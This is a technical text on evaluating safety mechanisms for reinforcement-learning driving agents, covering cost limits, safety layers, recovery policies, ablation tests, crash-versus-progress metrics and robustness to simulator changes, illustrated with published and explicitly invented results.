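To solve the constrained decision problem, developers usually turn the cost limit $\bar c$ into a penalty whose size changes during training. With $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for the average reward and cost of policy $\pi$, the agent maximises the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \bar c\big).$$

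The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts it with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - \bar c)\}.$$

The collision penalty adjusts after each round, so the designer no longer has to guess the right value. With a limit of 0.02 collisions per run, a multiplier of 50 and a step size of 100, an average of 0.06 collisions raises the multiplier by 4, and each collision in the next round subtracts 54 points from the agent's score. An average of 0.01 lowers the multiplier by 1.

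The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so the penalty is often too high by the time the agent complies. The agent then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and crashes return. Hazra and colleagues describe this oscillation and note that such methods are very sensitive to their settings.

Rare crashes cause a different problem, because the multiplier falls after every batch of runs without one. If an agent crashes once in 1,000 runs on average, about 37% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no crash. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds that algorithms which reuse old experience tend to underestimate future cost, because training favours actions whose cost has been estimated too low.

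An agent may also never meet its safety limit. In driving tests on the simulator SMARTS, Li and colleagues gave a penalty of 10 for each collision, road departure or serious rule violation. They limited the average penalty per run to 0.01, equivalent to one event per 1,000 runs before discounting. They chose this low limit so that training would keep pushing the penalty down. In the overtaking task, their own agent had 103 such events in 2,000 runs, about 50 times the limit.

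#### A safety layer

A safety layer checks each action just before the car carries it out and changes it as little as possible. In their 2022 study of junctions, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict how the action affects a danger score $c$ at the next time step:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ the next one, $a$ the action and $g(s)$ the network's output. If the prediction exceeds the permitted score $C$, the layer replaces the action with the nearest one that meets it:

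$$a^{*} = a - \max\left\{0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right\} g(s).$$

Suppose the action is a target speed, the current score is 0.2, each metre per second adds 0.1, and the limit is 1. The agent outputs 9 metres per second, which would give a score of 1.1, so the formula lowers the speed to 8 to bring the score down to the limit.

Safety layers typically fail because they don't check far enough ahead. A car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.3 metres to stop. A layer that checks only one step ahead may not detect a problem until the obstacle is 5 metres away, when no available action is safe. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) avoid this in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by checking whether every vehicle could still brake to a standstill. In simulations of a roundabout and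 an intersection, their filter prevented all collisions for policies that were unsafe without it. But the guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their positions without delay, which the oncoming driver at the parked van would not do.

Xu and colleagues also point out that a filter does not change the policy, so the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions and depends on the filter to catch them.

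#### A recovery policy

Some agents have a second policy, the recovery policy, for emergencies. A trained network estimates the future cost of the action that the normal policy proposes. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Its only goal is to keep the cost low.

The recovery policy has to act in the most dangerous situations, which are also the ones it has practised least. If the danger estimate is too low, the policy takes over too late. It may also face conflicting dangers. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) tested Recovery RL, a method of this kind, on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid both obstacles and falling over. The recovery policy ignored the obstacles when staying upright was given a high weight, and tended to collapse in front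 of them when the weight was low.

A car halfway past the van has a similar conflict, because braking reduces its speed but keeps it in the oncoming lane for longer.

#### A scorer that rejects risky plans

An agent can also propose several plans and use a trained scorer to estimate the collision risk of each. The agent then discards plans above a risk threshold and follows the best remaining one. The scorer's errors matter more as the number of plans grows, because the plan with the lowest estimated risk out of a hundred is often one whose risk the scorer underestimated.

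The scorer may also reject every plan. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, use a related design, in which a fixed geometric check rejects plans that come too close to where a learned model predicts other road users will be. The check uses only the most likely movement of each road user. When the researchers included every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. When no plan is acceptable, the car follows the centre of its route, which in the case of the parked van would take it into the back of the van unless something else made it brake.

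#### Results in MetaDrive

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* compared several of these mechanisms on 20 MetaDrive maps that the agents had not trained on. It counted each collision or lane departure as one safety violation.

| Agent | Mechanism | Success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lag | Cost limit | 63% | 2.56 |
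| TRPO-Lag | Cost limit | 27% | 1.57 |
| QPSL | Safety layer | 73% | 12.91 |
| REC | Recovery policy | 78% | 14.18 |
| LSTC | Cost limit plus a learned check of the next few states | 91% | 1.31 |

PPO and PPO-Lag use the same learning algorithm, so they come closest to an on-and-off comparison. The limit reduced the cost by 83%, and the success rate fell by 8 points. TRPO-Lag has an even lower cost but rarely reaches its destination. The safety layer and the recovery policy look weak here, but the study did not run their agents without them, so the underlying algorithms may account for some of the difference.

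### The rare-accident argument

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) raises the influential objection that no reward or penalty can teach an agent to avoid very rare accidents. In its example, an agent has an accident with probability $p$ and receives a reward of $-r$ for that run, while all other runs earn between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the average reward by only $pr$, which a little extra progress can easily outweigh.

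In a made-up example, a driving agent earns a reward of 1 for passing the parked van and 0 for waiting. A bold policy passes in 99% of runs and crashes in one run out of 10,000. A careful policy passes in 95% and never crashes. With a crash penalty of 100, the bold policy averages 0.98 and the careful one 0.95, so training favours the bold one. The penalty must exceed 400 for training to favour the careful policy.

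A larger penalty makes the average hard to measure. The variance of the reward grows roughly as

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^{2}.$$

With a penalty of 1,000, the bold policy's true average is 0.89, which is 0.06 below the careful policy's. But the variance is about 100, so an average over 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.1. That is larger than the gap between the policies, so the training algorithm would often choose the wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accident probability of one in a billion, where the penalty must be far above a billion and the variance is even larger. The learner also needs about a billion runs, on average, to encounter one accident.

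They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learner. In their design, the learned part chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which cars to let go first. A hand-written planner then looks for the path that best fits these choices without leaving the road or coming close to another car's predicted position.

The planner's constraints shift much of the safety problem to prediction, because they hold only if its predictions are correct. An oncoming driver who suddenly accelerates can defeat them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed the design on a merging manoeuvre using proprietary software, and they describe this as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They did not measure whether the constraints reduced crashes.

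#### The reply from constrained learning

A cost limit addresses part of the objection. Extra progress can't compensate for exceeding the limit, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier automatically, so nobody has to choose $r$. But the algorithm still has to estimate the average cost from runs, and a limit of one crash per billion runs is as hard to check as a penalty for a crash that rare. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for rare costs, and they identify underestimated cost as the main bottleneck in their navigation tests with simulated robots.

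Designers can make the safety signal more frequent by penalizing near misses and lane departures as well as collisions, and by training the agent on staged encounters in which crashes are common. The agent then learns from thousands of dangerous moments instead of waiting for one accident, although the staged encounters cover only the dangers that the designers thought to include.

Zhou and colleagues require the expected future cost to stay below the limit in every situation the agent can reach, rather than only on average, so safe driving on empty roads can't offset reckless driving at the van. However, their practical algorithm relaxes this requirement and weights each situation by how often the agent meets it, so a situation that almost never occurs in training still has almost no influence.

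The 2016 argument is still convincing, but only for agents that learn solely from crashes and only when they drive in ordinary traffic. It doesn't show that a hand-written constraint works better than a learned safety mechanism, and many systems now combine the two. Evaluators therefore have to test both designs the same way.

### Switching the mechanism on and off

The basic comparison runs the same base agent with the mechanism on and off, in the same scenarios and with the same seeds. For a mechanism that acts while the car is driving, the evaluator can either switch off the safety layer of a finished agent or train a new agent that never had one. A full test covers all four combinations of training and testing with and without the layer.

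Liu and colleagues tested three of the four for their shared junction agent. These are the success rates for left turns in SUMO:

| | Layer off in the test | Layer on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the layer** | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| **Trained with the layer** | Not tested | 97.1% |

Adding the layer to an already trained agent raised the success rate by half a percentage point. If each figure comes from 1,000 runs, as in the study's main comparison, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the true gain may well be zero. Training with the layer raised the success rate by 5.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the agent learned while the layer was correcting it.

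The layer's settings may explain why it had so little effect by itself. The published formula sets a target minimum time to collision of about 0.12 seconds, which is roughly one metre at a closing speed of 9 metres per second, too short a distance for any car to stop. The researchers used a larger margin in CARLA, but adding the layer to an agent that acted at random still raised success on left turns only from 37.5% to 39.4%.

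The missing combination, training with the layer and testing without it, would show whether the agent still needs the layer. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time in that test, a developer could remove the layer. If success falls to 85%, the agent has learned to rely on the layer, and a fault in it would be dangerous.

How much the layer helps also depends on the rest of the agent. Some versions had an attention module, which weighs how much each nearby vehicle matters. For agents trained only on left turns in CARLA, the layer raised success by 7.8 points with the attention module (81.8% to 89.6%) but by only 0.5 points without it (88.6% to 89.1%). Without the layer, adding attention lowered success by 6.8 points, so most of the layer's 7.8-point gain came from offsetting that loss. Reporting only the results with attention would greatly overstate the layer's benefit.

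The study supports the claim that these particular agents turned left more successfully after training with the layer. It can't show that collisions fell by the same amount, because a run can also fail by running out of time. It also doesn't report how much success varies between training seeds for the SUMO results.

### Giving both versions the same training and tuning

The version without the mechanism should get as many training steps, as much data and as many tuning attempts as the version with it. Otherwise a developer who tries 50 settings for the cost limit and one for the base agent will probably find an improvement even if the limit does nothing.

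Koran and colleagues fed a learned estimate of collision risk to the existing agent TF++ as an extra input. As a control, they fine-tuned one copy of TF++ on the same collision data without the estimate. They fine-tuned another copy with a noisy version of the estimate and a third with a version that peaks more sharply around the moment of danger. The table shows averages over three evaluations on 20 long CARLA routes. The number of collisions can be calculated from the distance and the rate.

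| Version of TF++ | Distance (km) | Collisions per km | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.94 | 1.647 | 161 | 4.44 |
| Extra training only | 97.11 | 1.730 | 168 | 4.38 |
| Extra training and noisy risk input | 89.86 | 1.871 | 168 | 4.44 |
| Extra training and sharper risk input | 104.29 | 1.609 | 168 | 5.07 |

Extra training alone did not help, so it can't explain the last version's higher driving score. In a comparison paired by route, that version scored 0.69 points more than the control (one-sided p = 0.007). The noisy version shows that adding an input doesn't help by itself.

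The evidence on crashes is much weaker. The three fine-tuned versions each had about 168 collisions, and the best one's collision rate was 7% below the control's only because it drove farther. Even if every collision were independent, two equally safe agents would differ by that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment supports attributing this trained agent's better driving score to the risk input, but it doesn't show that the risk input reduced crashes.

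A control can also show that one part of a change is harmful. *CriticalScenes* (2026) enlarged the SparseDrive agent's set of candidate paths from 18 to 27, then trained the agent on generated dangerous scenes. In 2,000 runs on NeuroNCAP, a test built around imminent collisions, the original agent collided in 52.7% of runs. With the larger set of paths, it collided in 57.0% before the new training and 28.2% after it.

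The larger set of paths therefore can't explain the improvement, and the fairest estimate of the training effect is the drop from 57.0% to 28.2%. But the control had no extra training, so a third version with equal training on ordinary scenes would be needed to show that the dangerous scenes made the difference. The same approach did little for UniAD, whose collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

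### Adding a simple safeguard and a cautious driver

A learned safety mechanism should outperform a simple hand-written rule. Liu and colleagues compared their agent with the Intelligent Driver Model, which succeeded in 73.4% of left turns, but this model is a car-following rule and so a weak baseline at a junction. A stronger test would compare the learned mechanism with a simple braking rule added to the same base agent.

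Hu and colleagues use a suitable rule as one part of their system. A forward radar measures the distance $d$ to the nearest object ahead, and while that distance is shrinking, the speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$0.4\,v + \frac{v^{2}}{2 \times 4} \le d - 2.$$

The formula uses a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, braking at 4 metres per second squared and a 2-metre margin. When an object is 20 metres away, the car may drive at up to 10.5 metres per second. The rule treats the object as stationary, so it is too lenient for oncoming cars. An evaluator would have to add their speed for the van scenario.

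The system has no newly trained parts. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, it reduced the unchanged VAD agent's collisions from 117 to 97, and from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. If a learned mechanism can't beat those results on the same agent, its training has added little. The comparison with VAD alone isn't entirely even, because the system uses radar, which VAD lacks. A learned mechanism should therefore receive the same radar data.

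The second comparison is with a very cautious driver, such as the base agent at half speed or with a rule to pass only when the gap is twice as long as necessary. Slowing down prevents crashes without any learning. If the cost-limit agent crashes as rarely as the slowed one and makes as little progress, it has learned only to drive slowly.

### Measuring crashes against progress

In an invented test, the base agent drives 1,000 kilometres and crashes 50 times. With the mechanism on, it crashes 30 times, and the developer reports 40% fewer crashes. But it waits so often that it covers only 650 kilometres, 35% less. The rate falls from 5.0 to 4.6 crashes per 100 kilometres:

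$$\frac{30/650}{50/1000} = \frac{0.60}{0.65} \approx 0.92.$$

That is a reduction of about 8%. If the crashes are independent, the 95% interval runs from a 41% reduction to a 45% increase, so the test gives little evidence either way. Suppose the base agent also made 1,000 attempts to pass a van and the new agent made 600, and all the crashes happened in those attempts. Both agents would then crash in 5% of attempts, so the mechanism would not have made passing any safer.

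Dividing by distance doesn't fully correct for caution. Hu and colleagues removed the part of their system that rewards progress and tested the result on 36 routes:

| Version | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the progress term | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the check on plans | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |

The version that often stalls looks four times as safe per kilometre. The researchers caution that a stalled car may never reach the place where the conflict happens. Its distance then excludes the most dangerous driving, so crashes per encounter are a better measure. The check on plans gives a cleaner comparison, because removing it changed the distance driven by less than 0.2%. But with only 27 collisions in total, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

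Agents with similar crash counts can also differ greatly in how often they run out of time. In the overtaking task of Li and colleagues, their agent collided in 99 of 2,000 runs and never ran out of time. A competing agent collided in 97 but ran out of time in 887. The researchers trained each agent only once in these driving tests, so the result doesn't establish a difference between the two methods.

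#### Separate limits for collisions and lane departures

Progress also matters for Zhou and colleagues' method, objective suppression. During training, it reduces the influence of the reward in dangerous situations by multiplying it by

$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i},$$

where $Q_i$ is the estimated future cost of danger $i$ and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the method reacts. With $\kappa = 3$, a total danger of 0.1 leaves the reward with 74% of its influence, and a total of 1 leaves it with 5%. Each danger keeps its own estimate and weight, so collisions and lane departures don't disappear into one total.

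The researchers tested Recovery RL with and without this addition on Safe Bench, a set of CARLA scenarios, using three training seeds for each version. A collision ends the run.

| Method | Reward | Collisions per run | Lane-departure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Recovery RL with objective suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

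Collisions fell by about two thirds, but the reward for progress along the route also fell by a third, which the paper calls a small decrease. Per unit of reward, collisions fell by about 51% and lane departures by about 41%, so caution explains part of the gain but probably not all of it. The comparison isolates the method reasonably well because both versions share the same base, but three seeds are too few to be confident in the result. Recovery RL's collision rate had a standard deviation of 0.16 between seeds, and a 95% confidence interval for its mean would easily include 0.078.

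Reporting each type of failure separately can also show when one danger falls while another rises. On the four-legged robot, a different setting of $\kappa$ lowered collisions from 4.36 to 2.93 per run but raised falls from 0.43 to 0.54. A combined cost would have shown only an improvement. On a company's own driving data, a variant of the method improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone. The improvement in collision rate was much smaller than on Safe Bench.

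#### Drawing the whole curve

Most mechanisms have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, such as the cost limit or the threshold for a takeover. Testing one setting gives one combination of crashes and progress, and the developer can choose a flattering one. The evaluator should test several settings and compare the resulting curve with that of the base agent at several speeds, much as Guan and colleagues varied CDCP's cost limit. Here is an invented result for 1,000 encounters with the parked van:

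| Vans passed | Crashes, base agent slowed down | Crashes, agent with the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | 45 |
| 800 | 40 | 24 |
| 600 | 25 | 24 |

At 800 passes, the cost limit prevents 16 crashes that slowing down would not. At 600 passes, it does no better than slowing down. A developer who compared the cost-limit agent at 600 passes with the base agent at 900 would report 60% fewer crashes, although nearly all of that reduction comes from slower driving.

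A new mechanism may also beat every fixed setting of an old one. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) made a filter stricter when the driving policy was less confident. In preliminary tests with small racing cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was built for, and the safety of the strictest fixed filter in other conditions. Comparing it with only one fixed filter would have missed one of these two results.

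Developers often say that a mechanism reduced crashes without hurting progress. Like a claim that no task got worse, this needs a margin, set in advance, for how large a drop is acceptable. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a study of robot arms, uses a margin of 3 points for task success. Its filter reduced the share of runs with collisions from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success went from 62.93% to 61.38%. The change in success was not statistically significant, but the data also could not rule out a change larger than 3 points, so the study doesn't claim that the filter left task success unchanged.

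### Logging every intervention

Safety layers, recovery policies and plan scorers act at identifiable moments, which allows a more direct test. The simulator saves its state when the mechanism first intervenes in a run. The evaluator then plays the rest of the run twice, once with the mechanism on and once with it off, and compares the endings. In this invented log, the mechanism intervened in 210 of 1,000 runs:

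| Ending with the mechanism | Ending without it | Intervention | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | Crash | Needed | 30 |
| No crash | No crash | Needless | 160 |
| Crash | No crash | Harmful | 8 |
| Crash | Crash | Too late or too weak | 12 |

The mechanism prevented 30 crashes and caused 8, for a net reduction of 22. Both versions of a run are identical until the first intervention, so 22 is also the total difference in crashes between the agent with the mechanism and without it. A paired test compares the counts of 30 and 8.

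A safety mechanism can cause crashes. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints*, the LSTC agent had a slightly higher cost at roundabouts and intersections than a competing method. The researchers attribute this to the agent's caution, because other cars hit it while it was waiting to give way. An overall crash count would not separate such crashes from those the mechanism prevented.

Interventions should be labelled as needed or needless based on what happened in the replay, not on the mechanism's own prediction. In one run from Hu and colleagues, the system rejected a plan because it overlapped a pedestrian's predicted position by 30 centimetres. The intervention was needed only if the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. A needless intervention may still have prevented a near miss, so the log should also record the smallest distance with and without the intervention, and the time lost.

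The replay requires a simulator that can restore its state exactly. If identical runs differ, the evaluator has to play each ending several times and compare how often each leads to a crash. A cost limit that acts only during training makes no interventions, so the evaluator has to compare separately trained agents.

The developer can also use the log to decide what to change. Raising the threshold would save time by preventing some of the 160 needless interventions, but it might also prevent some of the 30 that were needed. The 8 harmful cases need individual review. If most of them involve braking in the oncoming lane, lowering the threshold would probably cause more such crashes, and the developer should instead change what the mechanism does when it takes over.

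## Checking that the gain is not specific to the simulator

Even if these tests confirm that the cost limit prevents crashes at the parked van in CARLA, the agent may have learned something that works only there. CARLA's standard scenario always parks the vehicle in the same position, and the oncoming drivers all follow similar rules. An agent could avoid crashes by recognising this one scene, without learning to judge gaps in oncoming traffic. The evaluator therefore changes one part of the simulation at a time and checks whether the improvement remains.

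### Five sources of a local gain

| Source of the gain | Example at the parked van | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised scenario triggers | The agent moves over whenever it sees a warning sign | It crashes after the evaluator removes the sign, or swerves when the sign stands beside a clear lane |
| Familiar object models | The agent recognises only the few vehicles that CARLA parks | Crashes rise with a new object of the same size in the same place |
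| Predictable traffic | The agent pulls out because oncoming drivers always brake | Crashes rise when a different model drives the other cars |
| Physics or sensor quirks | The agent relies on perfect grip and exact positions | Crashes rise after small changes in friction, delay or noise, or in a second simulator |
| Training on the scoring rules | The agent stays just outside the distance that counts as a near miss | The score stays high while a safety measure left out of training gets worse |

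Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark just by choosing the settings that score best on it. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a driving agent, lists results for SPDM, a rule-based planner that compares several candidate paths at each step. With 15 candidates, SPDM scored 92.28 on nuPlan's common test set, Val14, but only 42.00 on InterPlan, which adds hazards such as construction zones and accident sites to nuPlan scenes. With 60 candidates, it scored 91.60 on Val14 and 63.66 on InterPlan. A developer who chose between these two settings using Val14 alone would pick 15 candidates, gaining 0.7 points there but losing about 22 on InterPlan.

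A gain that appears on two benchmarks may still be specific to the simulator if both benchmarks use the same one. *BLUE* adds a small network to SimLingo that decides when the agent should generate language before it acts. The network was trained on about 400 routes, with labels based on whether language had raised the success rate. The agent's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.27% to 76.18%, and its driving score on the long routes of Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 36. Both benchmarks run in CARLA, so the second gain is evidence that the method helps on longer routes, but not that it would help in other simulators.

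### What Fail2Drive found

*Fail2Drive*, released in April 2026, measures how much agents depend on familiar CARLA scenarios. It has 200 short routes in 100 pairs. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic and differ only in one targeted change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The changes cover 17 new scenario types. The researchers tested seven learned agents and a rule-based expert, averaging each one's results over three evaluation seeds.

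| Agent | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the learned agents fell by an average of 15 percentage points, and the mean of the seven relative drops is 22.8%. For a strong agent, even a moderate drop in success can mean many more failures. For example, PlanT 2.0's failure rate almost tripled, from 15% to 42%.

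The expert hardly got worse, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result is therefore little evidence that rule-based agents cope better with situations their designers didn't foresee, though it does show that most of the routes can be solved.

#### Blocked roads and the picture of a road

In one new scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The agent should stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the obstacle disappears and the agent can finish. PlanT 2.0's combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 69.5%, although the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects. TF++ had the smallest drop of the four strongest agents, at 26.7%, but it still didn't stop reliably.

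In another scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and in four of five cases it shows a full-size picture of a road. The combined scores of all four strong agents fell from around 100 to 0, meaning none of them completed a run successfully. In one run, SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture.

The picture can't be the whole explanation, though. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images, and the agents also failed in the remaining case.

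The matching familiar routes for both scenarios contain no obstacle. The drop therefore combines the effect of having to stop for an obstacle with the effect of that obstacle looking unfamiliar. A third version, with ordinary parked cars blocking the road, would separate the two. Unfamiliarity probably matters for TF++, since it stopped at every corridor that Bulat and colleagues had blocked with parked cars.

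#### Removing familiar cues

Construction sites give clearer evidence of memorised triggers, because both routes in a pair contain an obstruction. TF++'s combined score fell from 33.15 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign, and PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones but left the sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a construction site beside its lane when it should have driven straight on.

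Zimmerlin and colleagues had seen a related failure in TF++ at construction sites that force a car into the oncoming lane. The agent planned to return to its own lane while the cones were in the camera image. Once they left the image, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, even though its lidar still detected the cones, and it often hit oncoming cars.

The results most relevant to the parked van come from scenarios in which the agent must steer around something. In these scenarios, combined scores fell by an average of 33.6% across the four strong agents, compared with 7.2% in scenarios where they only had to brake for something unfamiliar. All four scored below 23 when unfamiliar objects blocked the lane. Turning a parked vehicle to an unusual angle also lowered scores, and TF++ and HiP-AD often perceived the vehicle as if it were still at its usual angle.

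These detailed results need some caution. Each scenario type has only about six pairs, so small differences between types mean little. Percentages also mislead when an agent starts from a low score. UniAD's combined score for steering around unfamiliar obstacles rose by 84.2%, but only to 13.0. CARLA's rules affect some results too. SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of cases when the signs were partly covered, up from 6%, because it stopped too far from the line.

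Fail2Drive explicitly does not claim that its results transfer directly to real-world deployment. It treats robustness in CARLA as necessary for robustness on real roads, but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is debatable, since an agent trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the simulated images look artificial.

### Testing a safety mechanism under shift

Fail2Drive compares whole agents. A drop in an agent's success rate doesn't show that its safety mechanism stopped working, because the rest of the agent may have got worse instead. Testing the mechanism takes four sets of runs:

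1. Choose scenarios that resemble the training scenarios, and make a changed copy of each.
2. Run the agent on both sets with the mechanism on and with it off, using the same seeds.
3. Calculate how much the mechanism reduces crashes in each set.
4. Compare the two reductions.

In this invented example, agents trained with and without the cost limit each make 2,000 attempts to pass the van in each set of scenarios. The changed scenarios use unfamiliar vehicles parked at odd angles.

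| | Crashes, cost limit off | Crashes, cost limit on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenarios | 120 | 48 | 72 (60%) |
| Changed scenarios | 180 | 162 | 18 (10%) |

The cost limit prevents 72 crashes in familiar scenarios but only 18 in changed ones, so three quarters of the benefit disappears. If $p$ is the crash rate in each cell, the loss is

$$(p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{on}})_{\text{familiar}} - (p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{on}})_{\text{changed}} = 3.6 - 0.9 = 2.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

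If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for this loss is about 0.6 to 4.8 points. The interval for the reduction in changed scenarios alone is −0.8 to 2.6 points, so the cost limit may have no benefit there. With 1,000 attempts per cell and the same crash rates, the interval for the loss would include zero. Comparing two reductions takes more runs than measuring one, because all four cells add uncertainty.

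The evaluator should report the reductions in crashes in both percentage points and percent. Suppose the changed scenarios were easier, with 40 crashes without the cost limit and 16 with it. The limit would prevent 24 crashes instead of 72, but the reduction would still be 60%, so the limit would be working as well as before on fewer dangerous situations.

The evaluator also has to compare progress in all four cells. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one agent's collision rate during training fell from roughly 45–85% to 31–48% when its overhead view of the road became less detailed, but it also drove far more cautiously and covered much less distance.

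The changed scenarios must also not be used to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. Fail2Drive has the same rule against training on its own scenarios.

#### When some cells are missing

*CORAL* (2026) trained an agent in one CARLA town and tested it in eight, with 100 runs in each. There was no other traffic, yet collision rates ranged from 1% to 25%. The researchers tested individual design choices only in the training town, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the design helped the agent in the others.

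*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a drone controller with learned safety constraints to a second simulator with more detailed physics. Over 100 flights, the penalty for deviating from the target velocity differed by only 13.2%, but the average deepest incursion into obstacles rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. Similar velocity tracking in the two simulators therefore didn't imply similar safety. Determining whether the constraints themselves had become less effective would require a comparison with an unconstrained controller in both simulators.

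#### A published example with all four cells

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, added a rule-based planner to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The planner drives whenever it finds an acceptable path, and the learned agent takes over when it finds none. The planner isn't a learned mechanism, but the test has the right structure:

| | Learned agent alone | With the planner |
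|---|---|---|
| No-collision score, Val14 | 91.46 | 98.39 |
| No-collision score, InterPlan | 90.00 | 97.50 |
| Progress along the route, Val14 | 92.26 | 91.12 |
| Progress along the route, InterPlan | 69.62 | 44.14 |

With the planner, the shortfall from a perfect no-collision score shrank by 81% on Val14 and by 75% on InterPlan, so most of the benefit seems to carry over to InterPlan's harder scenes. But progress on InterPlan also fell by 37%, so much of the improvement there may come from more cautious driving. InterPlan also has only 80 scenes, of which about eight failed without the planner and two with it. Both tests used the same simulator and the same kind of traffic, so they can't show whether the gain depends on either.

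### Replacing the traffic model

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the learned agent in different traffic. The agent had trained by self-play, with copies of itself driving the other vehicles. When copies also drove the other vehicles in the test, its at-fault collision rate was close to zero. When the Intelligent Driver Model drove them, the rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference.

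Testing an agent only in the traffic it trained with can also hide a real gain. On 1,000 scenes with many interactions, adding the planner left the overall score almost unchanged (59.53 to 59.37) when copies of the learned agent drove the traffic. The score rose from 54.05 to 61.07 when another learned model, tuned for a normal driving style, drove the traffic. An evaluator who used only the agent's training traffic would have concluded that the planner made no difference. These are overall scores rather than crash rates.

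A rule-based planner's performance can also depend on the simulated traffic. Peng and colleagues tested a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model, first in traffic that followed the same model and then in traffic controlled by a learned model. Its score fell from 72.42 to 70.75 on one set of scenes and from 62.26 to 57.49 on another.

In the parked-van scenario, the evaluator could simulate oncoming drivers who hold their speed, accelerate or move towards the kerb. Running the agent against each kind of driver, with and without the cost limit, would show which behaviour the benefit depends on.

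### Varying friction, delay and sensor noise

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, warns that simulated tests often ignore errors in how a car carries out commands. This makes safety margins look larger than they are. Long intervals between control updates can also hide timing failures.

A simple calculation shows how much these settings matter. A car at speed $v$ with a delay of $\tau$ seconds and a friction coefficient of $\mu$ needs a stopping distance of

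$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car stops in 7.4 metres. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 16.7 metres. A safety layer that learned when to brake under the first conditions would intervene about 9 metres too late under the second.

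The evaluator should vary one setting at a time in small steps, as Bulat and colleagues did with the width of a corridor, and plot crashes with the mechanism on and off. A gradual rise in crashes is normal because the task gets harder. If the benefit suddenly disappears close to the training value, that suggests the mechanism relies on that exact value. Once the separate effects are clear, the evaluator can combine settings, since a wet road and a slow computer may occur together.

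Sensor noise needs the same treatment. A 30-centimetre error in the van's measured position hardly matters if the agent normally passes with a metre of clearance, but it can cause a crash if the agent normally leaves only 20 centimetres.

Some developers vary such settings during training. The agent in *TerraZero*, for example, trained with random changes to how strongly a vehicle responds to steering and throttle. Testing an agent like this also requires values outside the training range, because the agent has already trained on values within it.

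### Repeating the test in a second simulator

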